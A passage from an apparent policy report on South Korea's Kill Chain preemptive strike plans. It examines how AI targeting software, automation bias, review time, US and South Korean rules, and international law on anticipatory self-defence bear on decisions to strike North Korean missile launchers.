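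The roles also overlap. An officer who chooses each target sees only the objects that score above a threshold someone else set. Israel's Lavender system, which searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza, is an example. Early reports said its operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. If so, commanders made the most important judgement when they accepted those levels, before the operator saw a name.

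### Fifty launchers in three minutes

Suppose software nominates 50 launchers at once and a commander has three minutes to decide, as in the often-repeated breakdown of Kill Chain. The commander would have 3.6 seconds per launcher. If the launchers were exposed for 12 minutes, the 6.6 minutes left would allow about eight seconds each. A 30-minute exposure would leave 24.6 minutes, or about 30 seconds each.

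More reviewers could spend longer examining each launcher, but the decision to start a war cannot be divided among them, because the president has to make it once for all the launchers together.

To compare the roles with illustrative numbers, suppose that 40 of the 50 objects are launchers and ten are lorries or decoys. One reviewer takes a minute per object and makes no mistakes. The advance rule requires two sensors to agree, which excludes eight of the ten false targets but also four real launchers.

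| Role | Launchers struck | Other objects struck |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each target | 2.4 on average | 0 |
| Approving the whole list | 40 | 10 |
| Holding a veto | 40 | 9.4 on average |
| Applying the advance rule | 36 | 2 |

The reviewer is flawless but has time to check only three objects. If the reviewer must approve each strike, nearly 38 launchers survive and could fire about 150 missiles, at four each. If strikes go ahead unless the reviewer objects, the reviewer stops fewer than one of the ten mistakes. The advance rule does better than the veto, but only because the example assumes a good rule. North Korea could defeat the rule with decoys that fool both sensors.

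As commanders get less time or more targets, they have strong reasons to move from choosing targets to approving lists, and then to vetoing the system's choices and setting rules for it. Some American officials expect this shift. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at a symposium that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024).

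American doctrine may already have moved away from having commanders approve each engagement. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. Commanders would supervise AI-generated recommendations and hold a veto, sometimes with only seconds to use it. This account is a software company's summary of a Bloomberg report, and the doctrine's exact wording may matter a good deal.

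### Where the saved minutes go

Supporters of decision-support software argue that it does the searching and leaves people more time to judge. CSET concludes from its studies of ammunition supply and air planning that such tools could make military work faster, with fewer staff, "while maintaining quality and human judgement". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) holds that human judgement remained central to targeting in the Iran war, although AI changed how people exercised it. For a single North Korean launcher, faster detection and identification could give commanders almost two more minutes to decide.

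Critics expect organisations to use the time saved to act faster or to handle more targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that militaries are giving up deliberation for speed. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate what they are shown (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

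Both sides can cite the US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to direct over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The totals are good evidence that the campaign was fast, averaging about one target every 2.9 minutes, but because many people shared the work, they are poor evidence of how long anyone spent on a target.

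Investigators could settle more with records of how long a person spent reviewing each nomination, before and after the software arrived, and whether that person opened a second image. If the supporters are right, review time should hold steady or grow as search time falls. The critics would expect review time to shrink, or the number of strikes to rise until the time saved is used up.

The share of nominations that people reject is harder to interpret, because a low figure could mean careless reviewers or good nominations. An exercise could distinguish these by planting known false targets. If staff approve 18 of 20 planted lorries, they are not really checking. Organisers could repeat the test with twice as many targets and the same staff to find the pace at which checking fails.

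The limited public evidence supports the critics in the case of large wars. The 18th Airborne Corps set a goal of 1,000 targets an hour in its experiments, and the best-known claim for Maven is that it reduces the staff needed. A first strike on one launcher is different, because a president needs the judgement to be right and gains nothing from hitting more targets. Choi warns that even in that case, faster judgements could start hostilities sooner and leave less time to communicate with the North.

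### How people respond to machine advice

Extra time is useful only if people use it to question the software. They can fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject that advice even when it is right.

Kahn and colleagues tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including South Korea. The civilians had done the same task in 2022.

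Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change it. The advice was described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants were told whether that source had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

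The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check it.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which that error could not occur. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

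Kahn and colleagues count every case in the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks too strong. About half the advice was right, so roughly 258 recommendations in these rounds were correct, and the researchers count 229 of those as rejected. But cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in many of the 229 cases they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

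The finding on automation bias is more robust, though its cause is uncertain. Cadets learn about AI and military decisions, which may have made them more careful. They were also much better at the task than civilians, who scored 52 per cent in practice, barely above guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in automation bias, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also volunteered, in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and 44.6 per cent of those invited took part.

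Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well the source had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that testing had been extensive and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kill Chain would put people in a much harder position than the study's participants, who were students judging one aircraft at a time, with no commander waiting and no consequences for a wrong answer. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas Maven's users see the software's label on the image from the start. Committing to an answer first may make people harder to mislead, so the study could understate the problem in real systems.

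The experiment also did not test missed alerts. If software fails to mark a launcher, a tired analyst may assume that nothing is there. Participants could not make this mistake because they never had to spot an aircraft themselves. In Korea, this mistake could matter as much as following bad advice, since a launcher that nobody examines can still fire.

Better software may not help as much as its accuracy suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose one system is wrong ten times in 100, and wary users catch eight of the errors, leaving two. A better system is wrong only twice in 100, but its users trust it more and catch only one error in five. An average of 1.6 errors then get through, so making the software five times more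 reliable reduces uncaught errors by only a fifth.

Evidence from serving officers is thinner. Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. They also cite Lushenko's 2025 experiment in the US military on trust in AI. That experiment and an earlier study of cadets suggest that military people trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. These opinions do not show what an officer would do with three minutes left. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments on sergeants and on mid- and late-career officers, who are closer to the people who would handle a launcher alert.

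### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues describe it as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one of their own.

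The US Navy's investigation supports most of this but shows that the system's role was less simple. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. One of them had left his equipment set to the area around the airport and had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft there. The system's data were correct, but the crew had to interpret them, and the main displays did not clearly show whether the aircraft was climbing.

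The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats and had reason to fear an air attack. The ship sent radio warnings and got no answer. David Carlson, who commanded an American frigate nearby, later wrote that he himself had judged the aircraft no threat.

In the cases worked out earlier, a South Korean president would have about as long to decide, and would also depend on other people's reports of what the sensors showed. The Aegis case is strong evidence that a person with the authority to hold fire may still not do so. It is weaker evidence for letting software fire, because Aegis had supplied accurate data about one aircraft and had not judged whether anyone meant to attack. People also make such mistakes without any software. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former member of a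 US Army Ranger platoon uses the platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for keeping human judgement.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, so a commander who approves 50 targets in three minutes does not obviously break it.

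Many Kill Chain weapons would also fall outside the directive's strictest controls. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, 2023). A missile fired at a launcher that an officer picked from a list would usually be semi-autonomous at most, even if software wrote the list and the officer had 3.6 seconds to look. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs weapons. That would close part of the gap, but such software would still not count as autonomous if a human approved its choices, however hurriedly.

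President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires annual reviews after that. No revised directive appears to be public. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a veto could satisfy. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

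The American AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three memoranda of 9 January and a speech by Hegseth that set an "AI-first" agenda to be pursued at wartime speed. *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine* (2026), by the Israeli think tank INSS, says the strategy treats a shorter cycle from sensor to commander as decisive in future wars. Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

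Hegseth has told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". But CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and otherwise sets no explicit limits on where in the sequence they may use AI. A Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but its text does not specify what that judgement would involve.

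None of these American rules binds South Korean forces firing South Korean missiles. Seoul has endorsed the legally non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. South Korea also hosted the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, which produced a non-binding document that supports appropriate human involvement. Choi reported in March 2026 that the National Assembly planned to pass a Defence AI Framework Act by mid-year. Her account of the wider plan covers organisation, data and infrastructure, but not how long a person must examine a target.

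| Rule or policy | Whom it covers | What it means for a three-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US forces | The system must allow "appropriate" judgement, with no minimum time |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | US national security agencies | Commanders remain accountable and must be able to correct the system |
| US AI strategy (2026) | US military | Pressure to decide sooner |
| Political Declaration (2023) | States that endorse it, including South Korea | Training against automation bias |
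| Defence AI Framework Act | South Korea | Unclear |

A South Korean president could comply with every commitment in the table and still approve a strike on a launcher after a one-minute briefing. Whether that approval would count as judgement depends on what he and his staff had decided beforehand and what they learned from the briefing.

### Protecting judgement under time pressure

Commanders can do much of the thinking in advance. They can agree on who joins the call, which places are off limits, and what evidence they need to strike a launcher. They can also rehearse with the president until he or she has answered the hard questions several times without a deadline. But if the enemy attack turns out to be real in every exercise, participants learn to approve strikes out of habit. In some exercises, the launcher should turn out to be on a drill, so that participants also practise holding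 fire.

Turning such decisions into a standing order to fire is riskier, because even a good rule will be applied to many harmless cases. Suppose a rule would wrongly trigger a strike in 4 per cent of harmless launch preparations, and North Korea makes 50 of them during a long crisis. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one needless strike is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87 per cent. Cutting the error rate to 0.4 per cent still leaves an 18 per cent chance. Rules prepared in advance are therefore much safer if they set conditions that must be met before anyone asks the president than if they allow firing without asking.

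A second source can catch mistakes that a hurried reviewer would miss, provided it is independent. On the Vincennes, several people repeated the same wrong report, which made them more confident but added no evidence. Carlson formed his view on another ship, but it did not affect the decision. For a launcher, one analyst could examine the radar image before seeing the software's label, while another checked a different sensor. Judging the image first might take ten seconds, as in the West Point experiment. The other sensor would usually have to be on a drone or aircraft already nearby.

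Large planning staffs used to do some of this checking as part of their normal work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst named Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to inspect. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 removes many who might have objected. Commanders could assign a few of the people freed up to look for reasons not to strike.

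Displaying uncertainty takes almost no time, and the cadets' response to the testing labels suggests that trained users take such information into account, although the civilians ignored it. The display has to show how likely the strike is to stop an attack, as well as how likely the object is to be a launcher. If software is 95 per cent sure that an object is a launcher, and analysts put the chance that such a launcher is about to attack at 17 per cent, the chance that the strike would stop an attack is about 16 per cent. Showing only the 95 per cent figure would mislead the person deciding. Kahn and colleagues report, from research on automation bias, that designs work best when they prompt users to check for themselves, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

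The default matters most when time runs out before a person responds. If the system fires unless someone objects, every interrupted call or unread message leads to a strike, but if it waits for approval, the same failure lets a launcher escape. The US Institute for National Strategic Studies proposes giving AI more latitude in sorting sensor data while requiring immediate human approval to designate and engage targets, which makes waiting the default for the most serious steps.

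If 40 real launchers escaped because nobody approved the strikes, they could fire about 160 missiles, some perhaps nuclear. After North Korea has attacked, that danger may justify letting strikes proceed unless a human vetoes them, or even standing permission to fire. Before a war, the case for waiting for approval is much stronger, because the evidence of intent is weak, other launchers would probably survive to retaliate, and South Korea would still have its interceptors. A president who wanted to keep requiring approval before a war would have to tell the military so before the crisis, and make sure that the software didn't let strikes proceed by default.

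## When the law allows a strike before launch

If North Korea fires a missile at South Korea, the South may lawfully strike the launcher. Lawyers disagree about whether it may do so before launch. Most who accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force before an armed attack has begun, require the attack to be imminent. Governments have interpreted "imminent" very broadly.

### The UN Charter and three readings of it

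Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The Security Council can authorise force, but China or Russia could veto a resolution authorising a strike on North Korea. The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately.

Not every use of force counts as an armed attack. *Article 51* (Nolte and Randelzhofer, 2012), a chapter of a legal commentary on the UN Charter, concludes that a state can suffer an illegal threat or a minor border clash without gaining the right to strike back across the border. A state that has the right may use force only to repel the attack, not to punish the attacker.

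The strictest reading of Article 51 allows self-defence only after an armed attack has begun. Its supporters point to the word "occurs" and to the danger of letting each government decide for itself that an attack is coming. Under this reading, South Korea would have to rely on interceptors to stop the first missile.

The imminence reading goes back to the destruction of the Caroline, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using to supply Canadian rebels. In December 1837 a militia under British naval command crossed from Canada into the United States, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Two people died. In letters to British diplomats in 1841 and 1842, the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

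Nolte and Randelzhofer find that most commentators now accept a right about as narrow as Webster's formula, or narrower. States have not agreed. When a UN panel endorsed force against imminent threats in 2004, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has avoided the question.

Webster's formula describes an attack that is coming. Kill Chain seems to fit his words well, since a president with 6.6 minutes to decide has almost no time for deliberation, but the president would have just as little time if the crew were preparing a test launch.

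A looser reading asks whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to stop an attack. It draws on principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012. He listed five factors for judging imminence:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
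- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- the likelihood of later chances to act in self-defence with less harm to others

The British government adopted the list in January 2017, when Attorney General Jeremy Wright explained it in a speech in London. Wright said in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2017) that one question for the government is whether this could be "our last clear opportunity to take action". Bethlehem had also argued that a state need not know exactly where an attack will fall if it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for expecting one. That standard would help Seoul, which cannot see where a raised missile is aimed.

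Bethlehem and Wright were writing about terrorist groups. In a December 2016 report, the Obama administration applied the same five factors to attacks by states. Dunlap (2017) quotes the report in *Assessing the legal case for the use of force against North Korea*. Wright still ruled out using force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place".

Critics thought Wright's speech had loosened the law. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* (2017) argued that a threat must be specific and identifiable as well as immediate. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part II* criticised Wright for leaving unclear whether the attack has to be imminent or only the need to act. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) cites the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who rejects the last-chance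 test outright. Roscini argues that if anticipatory self-defence is lawful at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

Relying on the last chance alone could also let a state with slower weapons attack earlier and on weaker evidence. Suppose a launcher will be exposed for 12 minutes. If South Korea's weapon needs 3.4 minutes to arrive, its last chance to fire comes about 8.6 minutes after the launcher appears. If it uses a cruise missile that needs 11.5 minutes, its last chance comes 30 seconds after the launcher appears. If the launcher will be exposed for only five minutes, South Korea would have to fire the cruise missile 6.5 minutes before the launcher leaves its tunnel. Bethlehem's other factors, especially the probability of an attack, guard against striking this early on weak evidence.

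### Five launchers

| Case | Only after an attack | Imminent attack | Last chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on a routine drill | No | No | No |
| Missile raised during a crisis | No | Only with strong evidence of a coming attack | Arguable |
| Missile raised after an explicit threat | No | Probably, if the threat is specific and credible | Probably |
| Launcher that has just fired at South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
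| Launcher that has just fired into the sea | No | No, unless an attack is about to follow | No, unless an attack is about to follow |

No reading of the law permits a strike on a launcher that is only taking part in a drill, because there is no attack to stop. But Seoul may not be able to tell a drill from an attack.

The readings differ most over a missile raised during a crisis. The possible harm is enormous if the warhead is nuclear, and South Korea may not get another chance to hit the launcher. But the probability of an attack may be modest. In the earlier example, a strong warning sign increased it from 10 per cent to 69 per cent, and a weaker sign only to 25 per cent. A lawyer who follows Webster would want evidence of an actual decision to attack, such as an intercepted order, while one who follows Bethlehem could accept more doubt because the possible harm is so great.

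Webster's test also requires that there be "no choice of means", and South Korea could try to shoot the missile down instead of striking first. That option weakens the case for a first strike if one launcher is about to fire one missile, but much less if dozens of launchers are preparing to fire together.

An explicit threat supplies some of the missing evidence of intent, but it is not an armed attack, so the strictest reading still forbids a strike. Under the other readings, the threat's weight as evidence depends on its wording. A threat to fire on Seoul at noon is strong evidence when crews raise missiles at 11.50, whereas a threat to attack if the allies invade is weak evidence if they have not invaded. North Korea has also made many threats that it did not carry out, so one more in the usual style adds little.

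Once a missile is on its way to South Korea, an armed attack has begun, and Seoul can respond before the missile lands. Roscini notes that the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein calls this "interceptive" self-defence. South Korea could strike the launcher to prevent a second shot. The strike would look more like punishment if Seoul knew that the crew had no more missiles and that no other attack was coming, but it could hardly know that within minutes. A missile that flies into open sea, as North Korea's tests do, gives South Korea no such right.

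An American first strike on South Korea's behalf would need a request from Seoul. Nolte and Randelzhofer explain that a state may defend another only if that state declares itself under attack and asks for help. Washington could avoid this condition by claiming to defend its own troops in South Korea.

### The argument that the Korean War never ended

Some American lawyers argue that the allies need no new justification because the Korean War is still legally under way. In setting out this case, Dunlap cites the Pentagon's law of war manual, which describes an armistice as only a suspension of military operations, during which a legal state of war may continue. North Korea has broken the Korean armistice and repeatedly renounced it. If its conduct ended the suspension, the allies could attack any North Korean military target, including a launcher in its shelter. Dunlap adds that the Security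 Council never withdrew its 1950 resolutions on Korea. He offers this only as a possible supporting argument.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 give the argument some basis. They allow one side to denounce an armistice after a serious breach by the other and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. 38 North's *Peace with Pyongyang* (2018) calls an armistice "only a weak safeguard" for this reason, and notes that both sides have continually violated the Korean one.

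But in 1907 states could still go to war largely as they pleased. The law professor Dapo Akande argues that the UN Charter has since removed the right to resume hostilities by giving notice. Seunghyun Sally Nam, who has worked on the armistice at South Korea's foreign ministry, places Korea between war and peace and concludes that the parties may use force only in self-defence under Article 51. Dunlap finds Akande's critique "not completely persuasive", but neither he nor the Pentagon manual explains why a truce should be exempt from the Charter's general ban on force.

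Just Security's *Is the United States (Still) at War?* (2026) goes further and treats a modern armistice as permanently ending the right to resume fighting. This argument is weaker for Korea because, according to the article, such an armistice needs the authority of the states involved, and military commanders signed the Korean one. 38 North adds that no government formally ratified it.

The 1950 resolutions are also doubtful support. 38 North argues that the UN Command had fulfilled its mandate by that September, when it drove North Korean forces back across the 38th parallel. Seoul also cannot easily claim to be free of the armistice, given its own past position. According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Are the two Koreas Now at War?*, the South Korean government and the UN Command both held in 2009 that the armistice remained in force and that North Korea could not end it by announcement.

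The argument also applies to North Korea. If the war has resumed, the North may lawfully fire on South Korean bases without warning, which is the kind of attack Kill Chain exists to prevent. Supporters of the argument could answer that the North never had a right to fight because it started the war in 1950, but an invasion more than 75 years ago does not make a strike necessary today.

### What the strikes on Iran changed

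The United States made a similar argument about Iran. After bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it had acted in defence of Israel. In a letter of 10 March 2026, it again cited Israel's defence, along with a continuing armed conflict. It also argued that any judgement of imminence must consider decades of Iranian conduct, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026).

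Six weeks later the US government stopped relying on imminence. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) argues that the conflict had been going on since at least June 2025, so the US did not need to show that a new attack was imminent before resuming fighting. If the same reasoning applied to Korea, imminence would hardly matter there either.

Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) replies that the department confused two bodies of law. One determines whether the rules for conducting a war apply, and the other whether a state may use force at all. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, but that did not make Russia's full-scale invasion lawful. The article adds that President Trump had himself declared the 2025 war over. The same confusion affects Dunlap's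 use of a 2014 International Criminal Court report that described the two Koreas as technically still at war. The court was considering whether the sinking of a South Korean warship was a war crime, not whether either side could resume fighting.

JIJ's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), an advocacy paper, defends the 2026 campaign as lawful and treats attacks by Iranian-backed groups as a single campaign of aggression. Most published legal opinion was against the 2026 campaign. More than 100 international lawyers signed a letter calling the strikes a clear violation of the Charter, according to Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn* (2026). The law professor Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon and that there was no proof its leaders would use one against Israel or the US. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted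 their military cooperation.

In a footnote, the State Department suggests that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state has a nuclear weapon. That goes well beyond Wright's position, and beyond the US position in 1981, when the US joined the Security Council in condemning Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor. The US held then that the capacity to destroy another state does not by itself justify force. The footnote would not help Seoul much, because North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and, on this theory, the last chance would have passed by then.

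The strikes on Iran have probably not changed the legal standard. Nolte and Randelzhofer hold that a new reading of Article 51 needs general acceptance or established practice, and that claims by a few states are not enough, even if others are slow to object. The political effect may be larger, because Washington would find it harder to criticise a loose claim of imminence by Seoul or Pyongyang. A North Korean law of September 2022 already allows the use of nuclear weapons if the leadership judges that an attack on it or on its nuclear forces is near.

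### Seoul's constitution and its officials

South Korea's constitution renounces all aggressive wars (Article 5) and gives treaties and generally recognised international law the same force as domestic law (Article 6). A strike that broke the UN Charter would therefore probably break South Korean law too. The constitution does not define imminence, so it adds little to the international test.

Article 3 of South Korea's constitution defines the whole peninsula as South Korean territory. A lawyer could argue from this that a strike on the North would not be an attack on another state. The argument would carry little weight abroad, because both Koreas have been UN members since 1991.

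South Korean officials have justified preemption as self-defence rather than as a continuation of the Korean War. In February 2013 General Jung Seung-jo, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told parliament that the South would strike first if the North was clearly about to use a nuclear weapon. Yoon Suk Yeol said much the same as a presidential candidate in January 2022. That April the defence minister, Suh Wook, said that the military could hit launch points and command posts if there were clear signs of a missile launch.

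Jung's wording fits the imminence reading, as does the white paper's requirement of clear indicators that the North intends to use its missiles. Suh's wording is too broad, because signs of a launch may only indicate a test.

### What counts as enough evidence

No treaty sets a percentage for how certain a state must be of an attack before it strikes first. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a state using force in self-defence bears the burden of justifying it to the Security Council. Wright spoke of acting in good faith and on "sound evidence". Nolte and Randelzhofer want a heavy burden of proof for anticipatory self-defence, with credible evidence that the government can put before the Security Council and the General Assembly.

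If a government took this to mean 90 per cent confidence, and started from a 1 in 10 chance of attack, it would need evidence 81 times as likely to appear before an attack as before a test. Few signs that a satellite can detect are that strong. An intercepted order to fire might be strong enough, but Seoul might not be free to publish it if it came from American intelligence.

Software could supply part of the proof, such as a dated image with a launcher marked in it, which outsiders can check. A score for hostile intent is much weaker evidence, because Seoul could not explain to the Council why it was high. Roscini thinks AI may help detect incoming threats, but doubts that programmers could turn necessity and proportionality into code. He also points out that many machine-learning systems can give different answers to the same input. Seoul would therefore have to save the original output.

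Some lawyers would give software a larger role. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argue that AI systems could lawfully authorise strikes even against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative. Shams, Raei and Ansari Mahyari, in *The Twelve-Day Iran-Israel War and Reconsidering the Criterion of Immediacy*, accept AI as an aid to judging immediacy only if a human makes the final judgement and the process is transparent. Their conditions fit Article 51 better, because a government has to give reasons for using force.

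### An honest mistake

Suppose South Korea destroys a launcher because it sincerely believes the launcher is about to fire, but the crew is on a drill. On one view the strike is illegal because no attack was coming. The ICJ has given this view some support by calling the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and leaving states no discretion over it. The UN's International Law Commission also left mistake off its list of circumstances that excuse a state's wrongful act.

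Others would judge the government by what it could reasonably have believed at the time. Bethlehem's phrase "reasonable and objective basis" fits this view, since a belief can have a good basis and still be wrong. An honest but careless belief would not be enough under either view.

The second approach is more practical for strikes on launchers. A successful strike destroys the best evidence of what the crew would have done, so investigators may never learn whether an attack was coming. They can still examine what the president knew, which doubts the staff reported and whether anyone had time to check again. If they found the strike unlawful, South Korea would owe reparations, and North Korea could claim that it had suffered an armed attack.

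The rules for individuals are different. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact clears a person only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Someone who bombs a bus believing it is a launcher may lack the intent to attack civilians.

### Choosing the target lawfully

International humanitarian law governs what forces may hit and how, whether or not their government was entitled to use force. A launcher taking part in a drill is a military objective, so striking it can comply with humanitarian law and still violate the UN Charter. An imminent attack does not by itself make a civilian lorry a lawful target.

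| Treaty | South Korea | United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Bound | Signed but not ratified | Bound |
| Rome Statute (1998) | Bound | Not bound | Not bound |

Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed rules. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This phrase has been hard to interpret, according to the legal journal *JUSTICE*.

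The United States is not a party to the protocol, but accepts many of its rules as customary law that binds all states. Since 2023 its law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. A combined strike could still cause disagreements between South Korean and American officers, because only the South Koreans have to follow the protocol's exact terms.

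"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law requires less checking in six minutes than in six days. But staff are still responsible for work they could have done long before a crisis, such as mapping villages near likely firing points, updating their lists of protected sites and testing their software on civilian lorries. A commander with 3.6 seconds for each of 50 launchers might be doing everything feasible at that moment, even if the headquarters had failed to do so in the preceding months.

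Asser Institute researcher Marta Bo argues in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that feeding a targeting system outdated data would itself violate planners' duty to take precautions. Such systems can flag old records and prompt staff to look for newer images. Bo adds that failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can help prove intent or recklessness.

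Proportionality means different things in the law of targeting and the law of self-defence. The law of targeting weighs expected civilian harm against the military advantage of a particular attack. Destroying a launcher about to fire a nuclear missile at Seoul could justify far more civilian harm than destroying one that has just fired its last missile. The law of self-defence considers the response as a whole. If South Korea struck 250 launchers because one crew was preparing to fire, it might use more force than it needed to stop the attack, even if it killed no civilians.

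Commanders' ability to meet these duties can depend on the weapon they choose. While a ballistic missile is in flight, the launcher it was aimed at can drive off and a bus may stop in its place. If the missile cannot take new instructions, nobody can call off the attack, even if a drone clearly shows the bus. An aircraft crew that releases its bomb only two minutes before impact has longer to notice the bus and cancel the strike.

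## False alerts, misfires and mistaken strikes on record

No one has struck a North Korean launcher, so the evidence on how such a strike might go wrong comes from other incidents. Officials in Hawaii, Japan and Seoul have told people to shelter from missiles that were not coming towards them. South Korean forces have fired a missile that crashed on their own base and have bombed a South Korean village. In February 2026 the United States hit an Iranian primary school that its database listed as a military site.

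### Public alerts

On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began a drill by playing staff a recorded warning that seemed to come from US Pacific Command. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who later said he had believed the warning, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm. At 8.07 a.m. phones across the state received an alert to take shelter from a ballistic missile.

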